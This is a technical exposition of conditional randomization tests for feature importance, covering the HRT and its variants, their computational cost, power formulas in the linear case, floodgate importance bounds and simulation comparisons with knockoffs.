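Suppose an analyst tests 500 features at an FDR target of 10%. If only one feature stands out, its p-value must be at most 0.1/500 = 0.0002 for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select it. With K resamples, no p-value can be lower than 1/(K + 1), so the analyst needs about 5,000 resamples per feature, or 2.5 million in all.

If a fit takes one minute, the original CRT takes 2.5 million minutes, or about 4.8 years. If a scoring takes 10 milliseconds, the HRT takes one minute for its fit and 25,000 seconds for its scorings, about 7 hours in total. The dCRT and LOCO each take around 500 fits, or a little over 8 hours. They would fall much further behind the HRT with a slower model. If a fit took a day, each would need about 500 days of computing, though the analyst could run the fits in parallel.

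Fewer than 5,000 resamples per feature can be enough if several features stand out together. With 40 such features, the cutoff for them is 40 × 0.0002 = 0.008, which p-values can reach with 125 resamples per feature. The original CRT would then take 43 days. But the analyst doesn't know in advance how many features will stand out.

However, 5,000 resamples are too few to select some relevant features reliably. With K = 5,000, a feature meets the strictest cutoff only if none of its resamples does as well as the real data. If each resample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the feature should be selected, but it passes with a probability of only about 61%. With K = 25,000, up to four resamples may do as well as the real data, and the probability rises to about 89%. Liu and colleagues therefore set K to more than five times the number of features divided by the FDR target, which gives about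 25,000 here.

Skipping features that the model ignores saves work in either test. Suppose a lasso gives nonzero coefficients to 60 of the 500 features. The analyst can set the other 440 p-values to 1, as Candès and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues prove that the p-values remain valid, because the change can only raise them. The original CRT would still take 300,000 fits, or about 208 days. The HRT's workload falls by a larger factor, because the lasso selects the 60 features using only the training rows, so the analyst can apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to those features alone. The strictest cutoff becomes 0.1/60, so about 600 resamples per feature are enough, and the 36,000 scorings take 6 minutes.

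### Storing losses on a grid

Tansey and colleagues speed up the HRT further by storing and reusing row losses. The holdout loss is an average over rows, and with a fixed model, the loss on one row depends only on the values in that row. The loss for each resample is therefore the average of a new combination of row losses, which the analyst can compute beforehand.

In the five-patient trial, for example, treatment takes two values, so scoring all five patients twice gives ten losses, one for each patient with their actual treatment and one with it flipped. Adding up one loss per patient gives the total for any of the 32 possible treatment columns without running the model again.

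A continuous feature has too many possible values to list, so the analyst replaces its range with a grid of, say, 100 points. The method then works as follows for each feature.

1. For each grid point, run the model on the holdout rows with that value in place of the tested feature, and store each row's loss.
2. For each row, use the feature's conditional distribution to assign a probability to every grid point.
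3. To make a resample, draw one grid point per row with these probabilities and average the stored losses.
4. Repeat step 3 K times and compute the p-value as usual.

In the example, 500 features with 100 grid points each need 50,000 scorings, which take about 8 minutes instead of 7 hours. The number of scorings no longer depends on K, so 25,000 resamples need no more scorings than 5,000 do. The analyst still has to draw the grid points and add up the stored losses. With 1,000 holdout rows and K = 5,000, that takes 2.5 billion draws and additions, but a computer does these simple operations quickly. Tansey and colleagues report that the grid makes the HRT 10 to 100 times faster when K is large.

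If a feature has few possible values, the grid can include them all, and the stored losses are exact. For a continuous feature, the resamples are slightly coarser than the real column, so the grid should be fine enough that this makes no practical difference.

The original CRT cannot use this method because changing the tested feature in one row changes the refitted model, which changes the loss on every other row. Some measures of accuracy also need a modified version of it. The area under the ROC curve, for instance, compares the predictions for pairs of rows, so an analyst could store predictions instead of losses but would have to repeat the comparisons for each resample.

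### Measured runtimes

Liu and colleagues timed the tests in R on simulated data and on breast cancer data from 1,396 patients, where they tested 164 genes for a link to cancer stage. All the tests used a lasso. The table gives average times in minutes.

| Data | Rows × features | Original CRT | HRT | dCRT | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1,396 × 164 | 443.3 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
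| Simulated, linear | 300 × 300 | 355.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Simulated, logistic | 300 × 300 | 309.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Simulated, linear | 800 × 800 | not run | 6.2 | 9.8 | 1.8 |

On the breast cancer data, the original CRT took over seven hours, about 140 times as long as the HRT and 550 times as long as the dCRT. At 300 rows and 300 features, Liu and colleagues estimated that the dCRT reduced computation by a factor of about 500 compared with the original CRT. Their lasso runtimes give a factor of about 590 for the linear model and 180 for the logistic model. They considered the original CRT infeasible at 800 rows and 800 features.

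The real gap in runtime is probably larger. With 25,000 resamples for each of 164 genes, a complete run of the original CRT would take 4.1 million fits. Finishing them in 443 minutes would allow about 6.5 milliseconds per fit, which is implausibly fast for a cross-validated lasso on 1,396 rows. The timed version must have skipped most of the fits or run many of them in parallel.

The HRT takes fewer fits than the dCRT, but it was slower on the breast cancer data because it had to score 25,000 resamples for each gene it tested, while the dCRT drew none. The dCRT can use a formula instead of resampling when the tested feature is normally distributed given the others. In the simulation with 800 features, the formula cut the dCRT's time from 26.1 to 9.8 minutes, and from 120.7 to 10.2 minutes for a version that also looks for interactions between features. Skipping the features that the lasso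 ignored also saved time. Without this step, the two versions took 46.1 and 47.1 minutes even with the formula.

These times would differ for other models. A lasso is quick to fit, which favors the dCRT, and the HRT in these comparisons did not use a grid.

### The cost of conditional models

Without refits, the test still requires learning how each feature depends on the others. In the 500-feature example, fitting one conditional model per feature adds 500 fits. If each of these also took a minute, they would add over 8 hours to a test whose scoring takes 8 minutes.

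The calibrated HRT of Tansey and colleagues, which guards against errors in the conditional model, fits 100 conditional models per feature, each to a different random sample of the rows. Their benchmark had 500 features, so each simulated dataset required 50,000 conditional models, all neural networks. At one second per network, fitting them would take nearly 14 hours. Tansey and colleagues report that their full method takes "between seconds and a few minutes" per p-value on a laptop. At one minute each, 500 p-values would take more than 8 hours.

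The conditional models don't involve the outcome, so an analyst who studies several outcomes on the same rows can fit them once and reuse them. A joint model of the features can also replace the separate ones. Liu and colleagues treated the gene measurements as jointly normal and estimated a single matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. If Θ is this matrix and every feature has mean zero, then the distribution of X_j given the remaining features is normal with

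mean = −(sum over k ≠ j of Θ_jk·X_k)/Θ_jj and variance = 1/Θ_jj.

One estimate supplied all 164 conditional distributions. This takes much less computation than training 164 neural networks, but is only appropriate if the features are close to jointly normal.

### Models that are expensive to query

The HRT's saving also depends on predictions taking little compute, which is not always true of TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables. TabPFN takes the training rows as input along with the rows to predict. It doesn't adjust its parameters to the new data, so there is almost nothing to fit. But it has to process the training rows again for each prediction, unless the software has stored the results of processing them.

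*Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (Salem, 2026) uses TabPFN to predict the outcome and also to supply the features' conditional distributions, which removes the need to train a separate network for each feature. The test draws 1,000 resamples per feature and recomputes the predictions for each one, so a dataset with 20 features takes 20,000 rounds of prediction. Salem repeated the test on five random splits of each dataset. Salem estimates that the computation grows with (n² + m²)·(K + 1), where n is the number of rows, and describes testing many features as "computationally nontrivial".

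With such a model, refitting takes hardly any more work than predicting, so the HRT loses much of its speed advantage over the original CRT. Storing losses would still help, because Salem draws each artificial value from 200 predicted quantiles and the test statistic is an average over rows. Storing each row's loss at all 200 quantiles would replace 1,000 scorings per feature with 200.

### One artificial copy and a paired test

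Watson and Wright avoid repeated resampling altogether. Their conditional predictive impact (CPI) uses one fixed model and a single artificial copy of each feature. For each holdout row, the analyst computes

Δ = loss with the artificial value − loss with the real value.

The CPI is the average of Δ. To test whether it is greater than zero, Watson and Wright use a paired t-test, which divides the average by its standard error (the standard deviation of Δ divided by √n'). For small samples they use Fisher's exact test, which compares the average with those obtained by flipping the signs of the Δ values in every possible combination and requires no further predictions. The number of combinations doubles with each row, so in larger samples the analyst draws them at random.

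The 500-feature example would take 501 scorings, or about 5 seconds. Making the copies takes most of the remaining time. Watson and Wright used knockoffs, and generating them for 13,064 genes took about 49 hours.

With a single copy, the result depends on one random draw. In the five-patient trial, suppose the copy flips the treatment in every row. The Δ values are then 4.80, 2.80, 2.00, 2.40 and −0.80, and only two of the 32 sign patterns give an average at least as high as the real one, so p = 2/32, or about 0.06. If the copy flips only rows 1, 3 and 5, the other two rows have Δ = 0. Two of the eight sign patterns for the remaining rows give an average at least as high as the real one, so p = 0.25. The HRT's p-value depends much less on chance because it uses many resamples.

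Paired t-tests can also go wrong when the feature is irrelevant. A good model barely uses such a feature, so the differences in loss are close to zero on every row, and their standard deviation shrinks along with their mean. This is a problem for LOCO in particular. Suppose the outcome y is pure noise and there is a single irrelevant feature x, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The model without the feature predicts zero. The model with the feature predicts b·x, where b is a small slope fitted to n training rows. The first loss minus the second is

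y² − (y − b·x)² = 2·b·x·y − b²·x².

This difference has mean −b² and standard deviation about 2|b|, so the t statistic is centered on −|b|·√n'/2 instead of zero. The slope is typically about 1/√n in size, so collecting more data does not remove the shift if n and n' grow together. With n' = n, a test at the 5% level rejects in only about 2.4% of cases.

Watson and Wright's simulations are consistent with this calculation, in that LOCO often rejected true nulls less than 5% of the time. But it rejected them too often when the model was a neural network and the data were nonlinear. One likely reason is that two separately trained networks can differ in accuracy by chance, and a paired test may detect that difference even if the missing feature did not cause it.

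The CPI avoids the shift because it runs the same model on both columns. If the null is true and the artificial values come from the correct conditional distribution, Δ is distributed symmetrically around zero, so its mean is zero and Fisher's test is exact. Shrinking every Δ by the same factor doesn't change the t statistic. In Watson and Wright's simulations, with 10,000 datasets of 1,000 rows and four kinds of model, both tests controlled type I error at the 5% level.

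A vanishing variance can still be a problem for the CPI when Δ is exactly zero on most rows. If Δ is zero on every row, the t statistic is 0/0. This can easily happen when the loss only records whether the predicted class is right, because a small change in an unimportant feature seldom changes the predicted class. With this loss and a logistic regression, Watson and Wright's 95% confidence intervals from the t-test contained the true value in only 74% of runs in one setting, compared with 96% for intervals from Fisher's test. With a loss that depends on the predicted probability, the t-test's intervals contained it in 95% of runs.

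### Replacing a feature with a constant

*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) also does without the conditional model. It replaces the tested feature with a single reference value on each holdout row, usually the feature's average over the training rows, and records the change in loss. It then tests whether the median change is greater than zero by counting the rows on which the loss rises.

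If the median is zero, this count behaves like the number of heads in n' fair coin flips. With 100 rows, a test at the 5% level rejects if the loss rises on at least 59 of them. That rule alone has an error rate of 4.4%, so the test also rejects about a quarter of the time when the count is exactly 58, which brings the rate to 5%. The result is exact at any sample size and needs no assumption about how the features are distributed.

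AICO requires one fit and 1 + m scorings, and the scorings take about 5 seconds in the 500-feature example. Giesecke and colleagues compared it with other tests on simulated data with 19 features, a million training rows and 500,000 holdout rows. AICO was more than 1,000 times faster than the HRT, the next fastest test. The HRT's time included training 19 neural networks as conditional models, and neither time included training the outcome model.

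AICO is fast because it tests a different hypothesis, one about the fitted model. It tests whether the model predicts better with a feature's real values than with the reference value. In the earlier example, the model is 0.7·X_1 + 0.3·X_2 and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. Replacing the irrelevant X_2 with its average of 0 raises the avoidable part of the loss from 0.018 to 0.09. If the noise in the outcome has variance 1, the loss rises on about 54% of rows, and with 10,000 holdout rows X_2 would almost certainly be significant under AICO. That result is correct for this model, which uses X_2, but it would be a false positive in a test of conditional independence.

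In simulations by Giesecke and colleagues, with seven irrelevant features in each of ten runs, AICO selected none of them at the 5% level. The HRT selected four of the 70, about what a valid 5% test should produce. The model explained over 99% of the variation in the outcome, so using irrelevant features could barely have improved its fit. As the researchers raised the correlation between an irrelevant feature and a relevant one to nearly 1, AICO selected the irrelevant feature increasingly often because the model could no longer distinguish the two.

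## What the mathematics says about power

The HRT's p-values are valid for any model, but its power depends on the model, the tested feature and the number of holdout rows, as a simple linear case shows.

### The gap in expected loss

The HRT rejects when the model predicts better with the real values of X_j than with nearly all the artificial ones. Its power therefore comes mainly from the gap

Δ = (expected loss with a resampled X_j) − (expected loss with the real X_j).

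Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, call this gap the predictiveness signal.

Suppose that the outcome is Y = βX_j + h(X_-j) + noise, that the fitted model predicts bX_j + g(X_-j), and that the loss is the squared error. Here h and g can be any functions of the remaining features. Write X_j = μ + U, where μ is the mean of X_j given the remaining features and U is the deviation from it, with mean 0 and variance v. A resample keeps μ and replaces U with an independent draw Ũ from the same distribution. Let R stand for the parts of the prediction error that involve neither U nor Ũ:

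R = noise + h(X_-j) − g(X_-j) + (β − b)μ.

The prediction errors are then

real column: R + (β − b)U

resampled column: R + βU − bŨ.

R, U and Ũ are uncorrelated, so the expected squared errors are E[R²] + (β − b)²v and E[R²] + β²v + b²v. Subtracting the first from the second gives

Δ = 2bβv.

The gap is zero for an irrelevant feature, whatever the value of b, because β is zero. The functions h and g do not appear in the gap, because mistakes about the other features raise both losses by the same amount on average. If the model has the right coefficient, the gap is 2β²v. Half comes from losing the feature's real value and half from replacing it with a misleading one.

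If b = 0, every resample ties with the real data and the p-value is 1, as it was for the model that ignored treatment in the five-patient trial. If b and β have opposite signs, the gap is negative, so the model tends to predict better with artificial values, and the test rejects less often than it would for an irrelevant feature.

The gap also shrinks if the remaining features nearly determine X_j. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9, v was 0.19. At a correlation of 0.99, v would be 0.02.

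### From the gap to power

The size of the gap does not determine power by itself, because the losses also vary by chance. For each holdout row, let e be the error that the model would make if X_j took its conditional mean μ. The total squared loss for a column with deviations u is

sum of (e − bu)² = (sum of e²) − 2b·(sum of e·u) + b²·(sum of u²).

The first term is the same for every column. If b is small, the last term barely matters, so the columns with the lowest loss are those with the largest b·(sum of e·u). Multiplying all these sums by the same positive number does not change their order. The p-value therefore depends on the sign of b but hardly at all on its size.

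Suppose b and β are both positive, and let s² be the average of e². The sum of e·u then behaves as follows.

- For a resample, it has mean 0 and standard deviation √(n'v)·s. In 5% of resamples it exceeds 1.645 times that standard deviation.
- For the real column, e contains βu, so the sum has mean n'βv. Its standard deviation is about the same as for a resample if the feature explains only a small part of e.

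With enough resamples, the power of a test at the 5% level is therefore approximately

Φ(√n'·β·√v/s − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The quantity s² is what the rest of the model leaves unexplained. It is the sum of the noise variance, the variance of the model's errors about the other features, and the tested feature's own contribution β²v. The table gives some examples with v = 1 and a noise variance of 1.

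| β | Holdout rows n' | Variance of errors about other features | s² | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 3 | 4.04 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.93 |

Errors about other features can reduce power as much as halving the effect would. Reaching 80% power requires about 6.2·s²/(β²v) holdout rows, so an effect half as large needs about four times as many.

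A correlated feature also needs more rows. With β = 0.2, 200 rows and no errors about the other features, power falls from 0.87 to 0.34 at a correlation of 0.9, and to 0.11 at 0.99. Restoring it to 0.87 would take about 1,000 rows at a correlation of 0.9 and nearly 10,000 at 0.99. Better modeling can't remove the need for these extra rows, because a near-duplicate adds little information beyond the other features. The analyst can instead replace both near-duplicates at once and test them as a group, but a rejection then doesn't show which of the two matters.

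Stricter cutoffs also reduce power. For the 500 features in the earlier runtime example, the strictest Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff was 0.0002, which raises the critical value from 1.645 to 3.54. The power in the first row of the table then falls from 0.87 to 0.22, and restoring it takes about 570 holdout rows.

A very large b reduces power because the neglected term b²·(sum of u²) adds random variation. For a normally distributed feature that is independent of the others, the first row's power is about 0.87 with the correct b = 0.2, but 0.77 with b = 1 and 0.49 with b = 2. Making b smaller than β barely reduces power until b reaches zero. The lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps, which does little harm here, but it sets others to zero, which removes all power for those features.

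Setting a weak coefficient to zero may still improve a model's predictions. Shaer and Romano therefore distinguish training for predictive accuracy from training for power.

### Dividing the rows

Only the n' holdout rows count in the square root, but holding out more rows leaves fewer for training. *Semi-knockoffs* lists this split as a source of lost power.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 rows and 101 independent features, each normal with variance 1. The tested feature has β = 0.1, the noise variance is 1, and the model is an ordinary least-squares regression. With t training rows, the errors in the coefficients of the other 100 features have a combined variance of about 100/(t − 102). The estimate b of β must also have the right sign, which has a probability of about Φ(0.1·√(t − 100)).

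| Training rows | Holdout rows | Variance of errors about other features | Chance of the right sign | Overall power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 0.14 | 99.6% | 0.37 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.25 | 97.7% | 0.62 |
| 200 | 800 | 1.02 | 84.1% | 0.53 |

Here, holding out half of the rows finds the feature far more often than holding out the usual 10–20%. If the relationship were harder to learn, training on more rows would help. *Floodgate* (Zhang and Janson, 2020) varied the split in simulations of a related method, with both linear and nonlinear outcomes. The best split differed between cases, but holding out half of the rows often came close.

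### Relationships that the model or the loss misses

The linear formula is a special case of a more general one. For any outcome and any model, the gap in squared loss is

Δ is twice the covariance between the true mean of Y and the model's prediction as X_j varies with X_-j held fixed, averaged over X_-j.

The model's predictions must therefore tend to move with the true mean when X_j changes, but they need not be accurate. A straight line fails in the earlier example where the outcome is the square of the feature. The covariance is zero for every slope, so adding holdout rows does not bring the power toward 1. An additive model can also miss a feature that affects the outcome only through its product with another feature.

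With squared loss, no model produces a gap if the feature affects only the spread of the outcome. Suppose a fair coin assigns a treatment that leaves the mean of a normal outcome at 0 but raises its standard deviation from 1 to 3. The true mean is constant, so the covariance is zero. But the conditional independence null is false, and a model that predicts the whole distribution can reveal this. If the loss is the negative log of the model's predicted density at the observed outcome, the correct model has a gap of 0.89.

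### The best statistic against a specific alternative

Katsevich and Ramdas (2021), in *On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X*, prove that this second kind of loss is the best choice when the model is correct. Suppose we want to detect one specific relationship, in which the outcome has density p(y | x, z) given the tested feature x and the remaining features z. Among all tests that are valid under the model-X assumption, the most powerful is the conditional randomization test whose statistic is the likelihood,

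p(y_1 | x_1, z_1) × … × p(y_n | x_n, z_n).

The proof goes as follows.

1. The null allows many distributions of the outcome, but any test that is valid for all of them must also be valid with y and z held fixed.
2. With y and z fixed, the null gives the tested column a single known distribution, P(x | z). The specific alternative also gives it a single distribution, P(x | y, z).
3. For a choice between two fully specified distributions, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result, states that the most powerful test rejects when the ratio P(x | y, z)/P(x | z) is large.
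4. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals p(y | x, z)/p(y | z). The denominator does not involve x, so ranking columns by the ratio is the same as ranking them by the likelihood.

If the noise is normal with constant variance, the column with the highest likelihood is the one with the lowest squared loss. An HRT that used the true model and squared loss would therefore be the best possible test on its holdout rows. For a yes-or-no outcome, the matching loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the observed class, rather than the error rate.

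Katsevich and Ramdas note that this result favors statistics based on loss over those based on coefficients, such as the lasso coefficient in the original CRT. They leave open which kind has more power in practice, where a fitted model has to replace the unknown true relationship.

They also measure the price of an imperfect model. Their statistic multiplies the outcome's residual, Y − g(X_-j), by the feature's deviation from its conditional mean and adds up the products over the rows. The function g comes from separate training data. For effects that shrink in proportion to 1/√n', so that power settles between 0 and 1, they prove that the power approaches that of a normal test with mean

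√n'·β·√v/√(noise variance + prediction error of g).

This agrees with the formula for the HRT, because a small effect contributes almost nothing to s². If v differs between rows, the prediction error is an average that gives more weight to rows where X_j varies more. Mistakes on rows where the other features determine X_j don't count.

For a fixed nonzero β, Katsevich and Ramdas show that the power of their test approaches 1 as rows are added, however poor g is, provided that some averages stay finite. The HRT lacks this guarantee: it has no power if b is zero and almost none if b has the wrong sign. Their statistic does not contain the coefficient b and can detect a link in either direction. Testing both directions raises the cutoff from 1.645 to 1.96, which would lower the power in the first example from 0.87 to 0.79.

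### Statistics that use every row

Wang and Janson (2020), in *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs*, study tests that fit and test on the same n rows. They consider linear regressions with normally distributed features, where the number of features m grows in proportion to n. The tested feature has a conditional variance of 1. They derive the power of the CRT with three statistics:

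- the marginal covariance, which is the average of X_j·Y and ignores the other features;
- the ordinary least-squares coefficient of X_j;
- the dCRT's distilled lasso statistic, which is the covariance between the lasso's residual and X_j's deviation from its conditional mean.

In each case, one-sided power at the 5% level approaches Φ(signal − 1.645). The table below gives the signals, where σ² is the noise variance and w is the variance that the other features contribute to the outcome. The last two columns apply the formulas to 200 rows of data with β = 0.2, σ² = 1 and w = 3.

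| Statistic | Signal | Power, 100 features | Power, 180 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal covariance | √n·β/√(σ² + w) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Least-squares coefficient | √n·β·√(1 − m/n)/σ | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Distilled lasso | √n·β/τ | depends on the penalty | depends on the penalty |

The marginal covariance leaves the influence of all the other features in the noise. Least squares removes that influence but has to estimate m coefficients, which reduces its power as m approaches n. In this example, least squares has more power than the marginal covariance when there are fewer than 150 features, and less when there are more than 150.

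For the lasso, τ² is the noise variance plus the lasso's prediction error on new data. Wang and Janson prove this formula only for independent features. An infinite penalty turns the distilled lasso statistic into the marginal covariance, and a penalty of zero gives it the power of least squares. With the best penalty, it is therefore at least as powerful as both. The exact penalty made little difference in their calculations. In their simulations, the statistic had power comparable to an oracle test, which is the best possible test when the distribution of the coefficients is known. They chose the penalty from the theory, which requires more knowledge than an analyst normally has.

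Katsevich and Ramdas point out that this lasso formula matches their own, even though their model comes from separate rows. Fitting on the test rows therefore did not weaken the signal. Splitting the data so that a share π of the rows goes to training multiplies the signal by √(1 − π), and the lasso also predicts less accurately because it learns from fewer rows. Holding out 20% of the rows for testing multiplies the signal by 0.45, not counting the loss in accuracy.

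The analysis also helps explain why the original CRT found more features than knockoffs in the simulation by Candès and colleagues. Wang and Janson prove that, when the features are independent and the test statistic is the marginal covariance, CRT p-values have a signal √2 times as strong as knockoffs do, equivalent to doubling the number of rows. Knockoffs compare each feature with one artificial copy whose statistic is as noisy as the real one, so the difference has twice the variance. The factor is larger for least squares, about 2.4 with 40 features per 100 rows, because the copies also double the number of coefficients. These factors apply when the analyst knows the direction of the effects. Otherwise the advantage can be smaller, and with the lasso it almost disappeared at 2.5 rows per feature.

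In the same setting, they prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has the same power and FDR in the limit as it would with independent p-values. This supports applying the procedure to CRT p-values, but only for these three statistics and independent normal features.

Choosing which rows to measure can also raise power. Geneticists, for example, may sequence only people with extreme values of a trait. The CRT remains valid because, under the null, the outcome carries no information about X_j given X_-j. Wang and Janson show that the signal for the marginal covariance grows in proportion to the root mean square of the selected outcomes. Measuring only the top and bottom 10% of a normally distributed outcome would multiply the signal by 1.8, equivalent to having 3.2 times as many rows.

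### Why a non-rejection is not evidence of irrelevance

A large p-value may mean that the feature is irrelevant. It may also mean that the model gave the feature no weight or the wrong sign, that the loss was insensitive to the effect, that another feature nearly duplicates it, or that there were too few rows. *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (2025) states more generally that a CRT fails to reject if its statistic does not distinguish the null from the alternative.

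Suppose half of the tested features are relevant and the test has power 0.41 for each relevant feature. The test then misses 59% of the relevant features and correctly leaves 95% of the irrelevant ones unselected. As a result, 0.59/(0.59 + 0.95), or 38%, of the unselected features are relevant.

A non-rejection is more informative when power is high. With 200 holdout rows, the HRT has 80% power when β√v is about 0.18 times s, so a non-rejection is some evidence against effects much larger than that. This reasoning assumes that the relationship is linear and that the model has the correct sign.

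Zhang and Janson prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They measure a feature's importance by the minimum mean squared error gap, or mMSE gap,

I² = (lowest possible squared error without X_j) − (lowest possible squared error with X_j).

In the linear example, I² = β²v. A tight upper confidence bound on I² would let an analyst conclude that a feature matters very little, but the bound cannot be tight if the features are continuous and it has to be valid in large samples for every relationship between features and outcome. For some relationships, a 95% bound exceeds the true I² by at least the noise variance in about 95% of large samples, even when the features' distribution is known.

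Noise can look just like a very irregular function. If the outcome depended only on the tenth decimal place of X_j, no realistic dataset would distinguish it from pure noise. An analyst can rule out such relationships by assuming, for instance, that the outcome changes smoothly with the feature, but this abandons the model-X approach of assuming nothing about the outcome.

### Effect sizes and the floodgate bound

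The signal √n'·β·√v/s grows with the number of holdout rows, n', so a small p-value does not mean the effect is large. Take a feature with v = 1 and a noise variance of 1. With β = 0.02 and 100,000 holdout rows, the signal is 6.3 and the p-value will almost always be the smallest possible, 1/(K + 1), but the feature explains only 0.04% of the variance that the other features leave unexplained. With β = 0.5 and 10 holdout rows, the feature explains 20% of that variance, but a typical p-value is about 0.08.

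The loss gap, which Reyero-Lobo and colleagues interpret as an effect size, depends on the model as well as the feature, so it does not measure the feature's importance alone. Halving b halves the gap 2bβv, even though the feature and the outcome are unchanged.

If the model equals the true mean of Y given all the features, the gap is exactly 2·I². *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) likewise relates importance scores from conditional resampling to the total Sobol index, the sensitivity-analysis term for this kind of quantity. For an imperfect model, half the gap can be larger or smaller than I². For example, if b = 2β, half the gap is 2β²v, twice the true importance.

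Zhang and Janson solve this problem by dividing half the gap by the typical size of the model's response to the feature:

F = (Δ/2)/√(average variance of the model's prediction as X_j varies with X_-j fixed).

They prove that F is never greater than I, the square root of the mMSE gap, and that the two are equal if the model is correct. This holds because Δ/2 is an average covariance between the true mean and the prediction, and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Dividing by the prediction's standard deviation therefore gives at most the standard deviation of the true mean, which is I. In the linear example, F = bβv/(|b|√v). The size of b cancels, leaving |β|√v if the sign of b is right and −|β|√v if it is wrong. The HRT's signal is √n'·F/s.

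Their method, called floodgate, turns F into a lower confidence bound on importance. It uses the same ingredients as the HRT:

1. Fit a model on training rows.
2. On each holdout row, compute the prediction with the real X_j and with several artificial values.
3. Multiply the outcome by the difference between the real prediction and the average artificial one. The mean of these products over the rows estimates Δ/2.
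4. Compute the variance of the artificial predictions on each row, and average it over the rows.
5. Divide the result of step 3 by the square root of the result of step 4 to estimate F.
6. Subtract 1.645 standard errors and replace a negative result with zero.

In large samples, the result is at or below the true I with probability at least about 95%, however bad the model is. Unlike the HRT's p-value, the bound has no exact guarantee in small samples. Zhang and Janson found that two artificial values per row worked almost as well as an unlimited number, so step 2 takes little computation. In step 3, the analyst can reduce noise by subtracting a prediction based on X_-j from the outcome.

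With β = 0.2, v = 1 and unit noise, the true I is 0.2. If the model estimates the other features' contribution correctly and the analyst subtracts it, 200 holdout rows give a standard error of about 0.07 and a typical lower bound of 0.08. With 1,000 rows, the bound rises to about 0.15. If errors in the estimated contribution add 3 to the noise variance, the standard error at 200 rows doubles and the typical bound is zero. A bound of zero, like a large p-value, therefore does not show that a feature is irrelevant.

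The choice of model matters in the same way as for the HRT. In simulations with a linear outcome, Zhang and Janson got tighter bounds from ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, than from the lasso. When the outcome was strongly nonlinear, random forests and sparse additive models, which sum a curve for each selected feature, did better than both ridge regression and the lasso. *Total Variation Floodgate for Variable Importance Inference in Classification* (Wang, Janson and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to categorical outcomes.

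In an application to genetic data, lower bounds on importance revealed differences among selected features that the list of selections did not show. Earlier researchers had used knockoffs to select blocks of genetic markers related to platelet count in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, at several resolutions, from long stretches of the genome to short ones. Zhang and Janson computed lower bounds for the selected blocks on chromosome 12 and found that importance varied widely among them, with a bound of zero for some. The resolution of a selection also did not indicate its importance. In many pairs of locations, the one that the knockoffs had located more precisely had the smaller lower bound.

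## Simulations on the choice of model

In the linear case, the HRT's power depends on whether the model gives the tested feature a coefficient with the right sign and on how well the model predicts the rest of the outcome. Real models differ in both respects. Researchers can measure how much this matters in simulations, where they know which features are relevant.

### Nine models on one benchmark

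Tansey and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each with 500 rows and 500 features. Each feature mixes, in equal parts, a normal variable shared by the whole row and one of its own, so any two features have a correlation of 0.5. Forty features are relevant. They enter the outcome in ten groups of four, each of the form

w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + tanh(w_3·x_3 + w_4·x_4),

where the w's are weights and tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 completes the outcome. The benchmark adapts an earlier one with only four relevant features. The HRT had found nearly all of those with almost no false selections, so Tansey and colleagues made the task harder.

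They ran nine types of model through the cross-validated HRT, in which five models each train on 400 rows and test the other 100. The loss was the squared error, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selected features at a 10% FDR target. Five of the models were linear:

- ordinary least squares;
- partial least squares, which first compresses the features into ten combinations;
- the lasso;
- the elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients to the lasso's penalty;
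- Bayesian ridge regression.

The other four models could fit curves: kernel ridge regression with cubic polynomials, a support vector machine, a random forest with 20 trees, and a neural network with two layers of 200 units.

Tansey and colleagues ranked the models by r², the share of the variation in held-out outcomes that the predictions explain. Power rose roughly with r². The lasso had the highest power, finding about 45% of the relevant features (18 of 40). Within a single type of model, fits that predicted better also tended to find more features.

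A linear model did best even though the outcome was partly nonlinear, because tanh always increases, so a straight line still gets the direction of each effect right, and because 400 rows are few for a flexible model with 500 features. Shaer and Romano later found that the lasso and the elastic net also had more power than a neural network when the outcome was the cube of a weighted sum, which always increases with that sum. When the outcome was instead a sum of 15 products of two features, linear models found no relevant features, while a neural network trained on 2,000 rows found some.

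The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure exaggerates differences between models, because its cutoff loosens as more features have small p-values. Suppose that all 40 relevant features have the same signal, √n'·β·√v/s, and that the p-values are independent. With a signal of 2.5, a single test at the 5% level has a power of 0.80, and the procedure finds about 43% of the relevant features. If the signal is 20% lower, at 2.0, the single test has a power of 0.64, but the procedure finds about 16% of the relevant features.

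### The gap between the HRT and knockoffs

Lasso knockoffs found only about 15% of the relevant features in the same benchmark. Both methods used a lasso, but knockoffs measured importance by the size of a coefficient instead of by holdout loss, and they selected features with a different rule. Tansey and colleagues built a hybrid to find out which difference mattered:

1. Fit the models and record the holdout loss, as in the cross-validated HRT.
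2. For each feature, draw a single resample and record the rise in loss, w_j.
3. Find the smallest threshold ω for which (1 + number of features with w_j ≤ −ω) / (number of features with w_j ≥ ω) is at most 0.1.
4. Select the features with w_j ≥ ω.

Step 3 is the knockoff rule. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so the number of large negative values estimates how many large positive values are false selections.

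The hybrid had about as much power as the HRT. Tansey and colleagues concluded that the coefficient statistic probably explains the low power of lasso knockoffs in this simulation, and that the selection rule does not.

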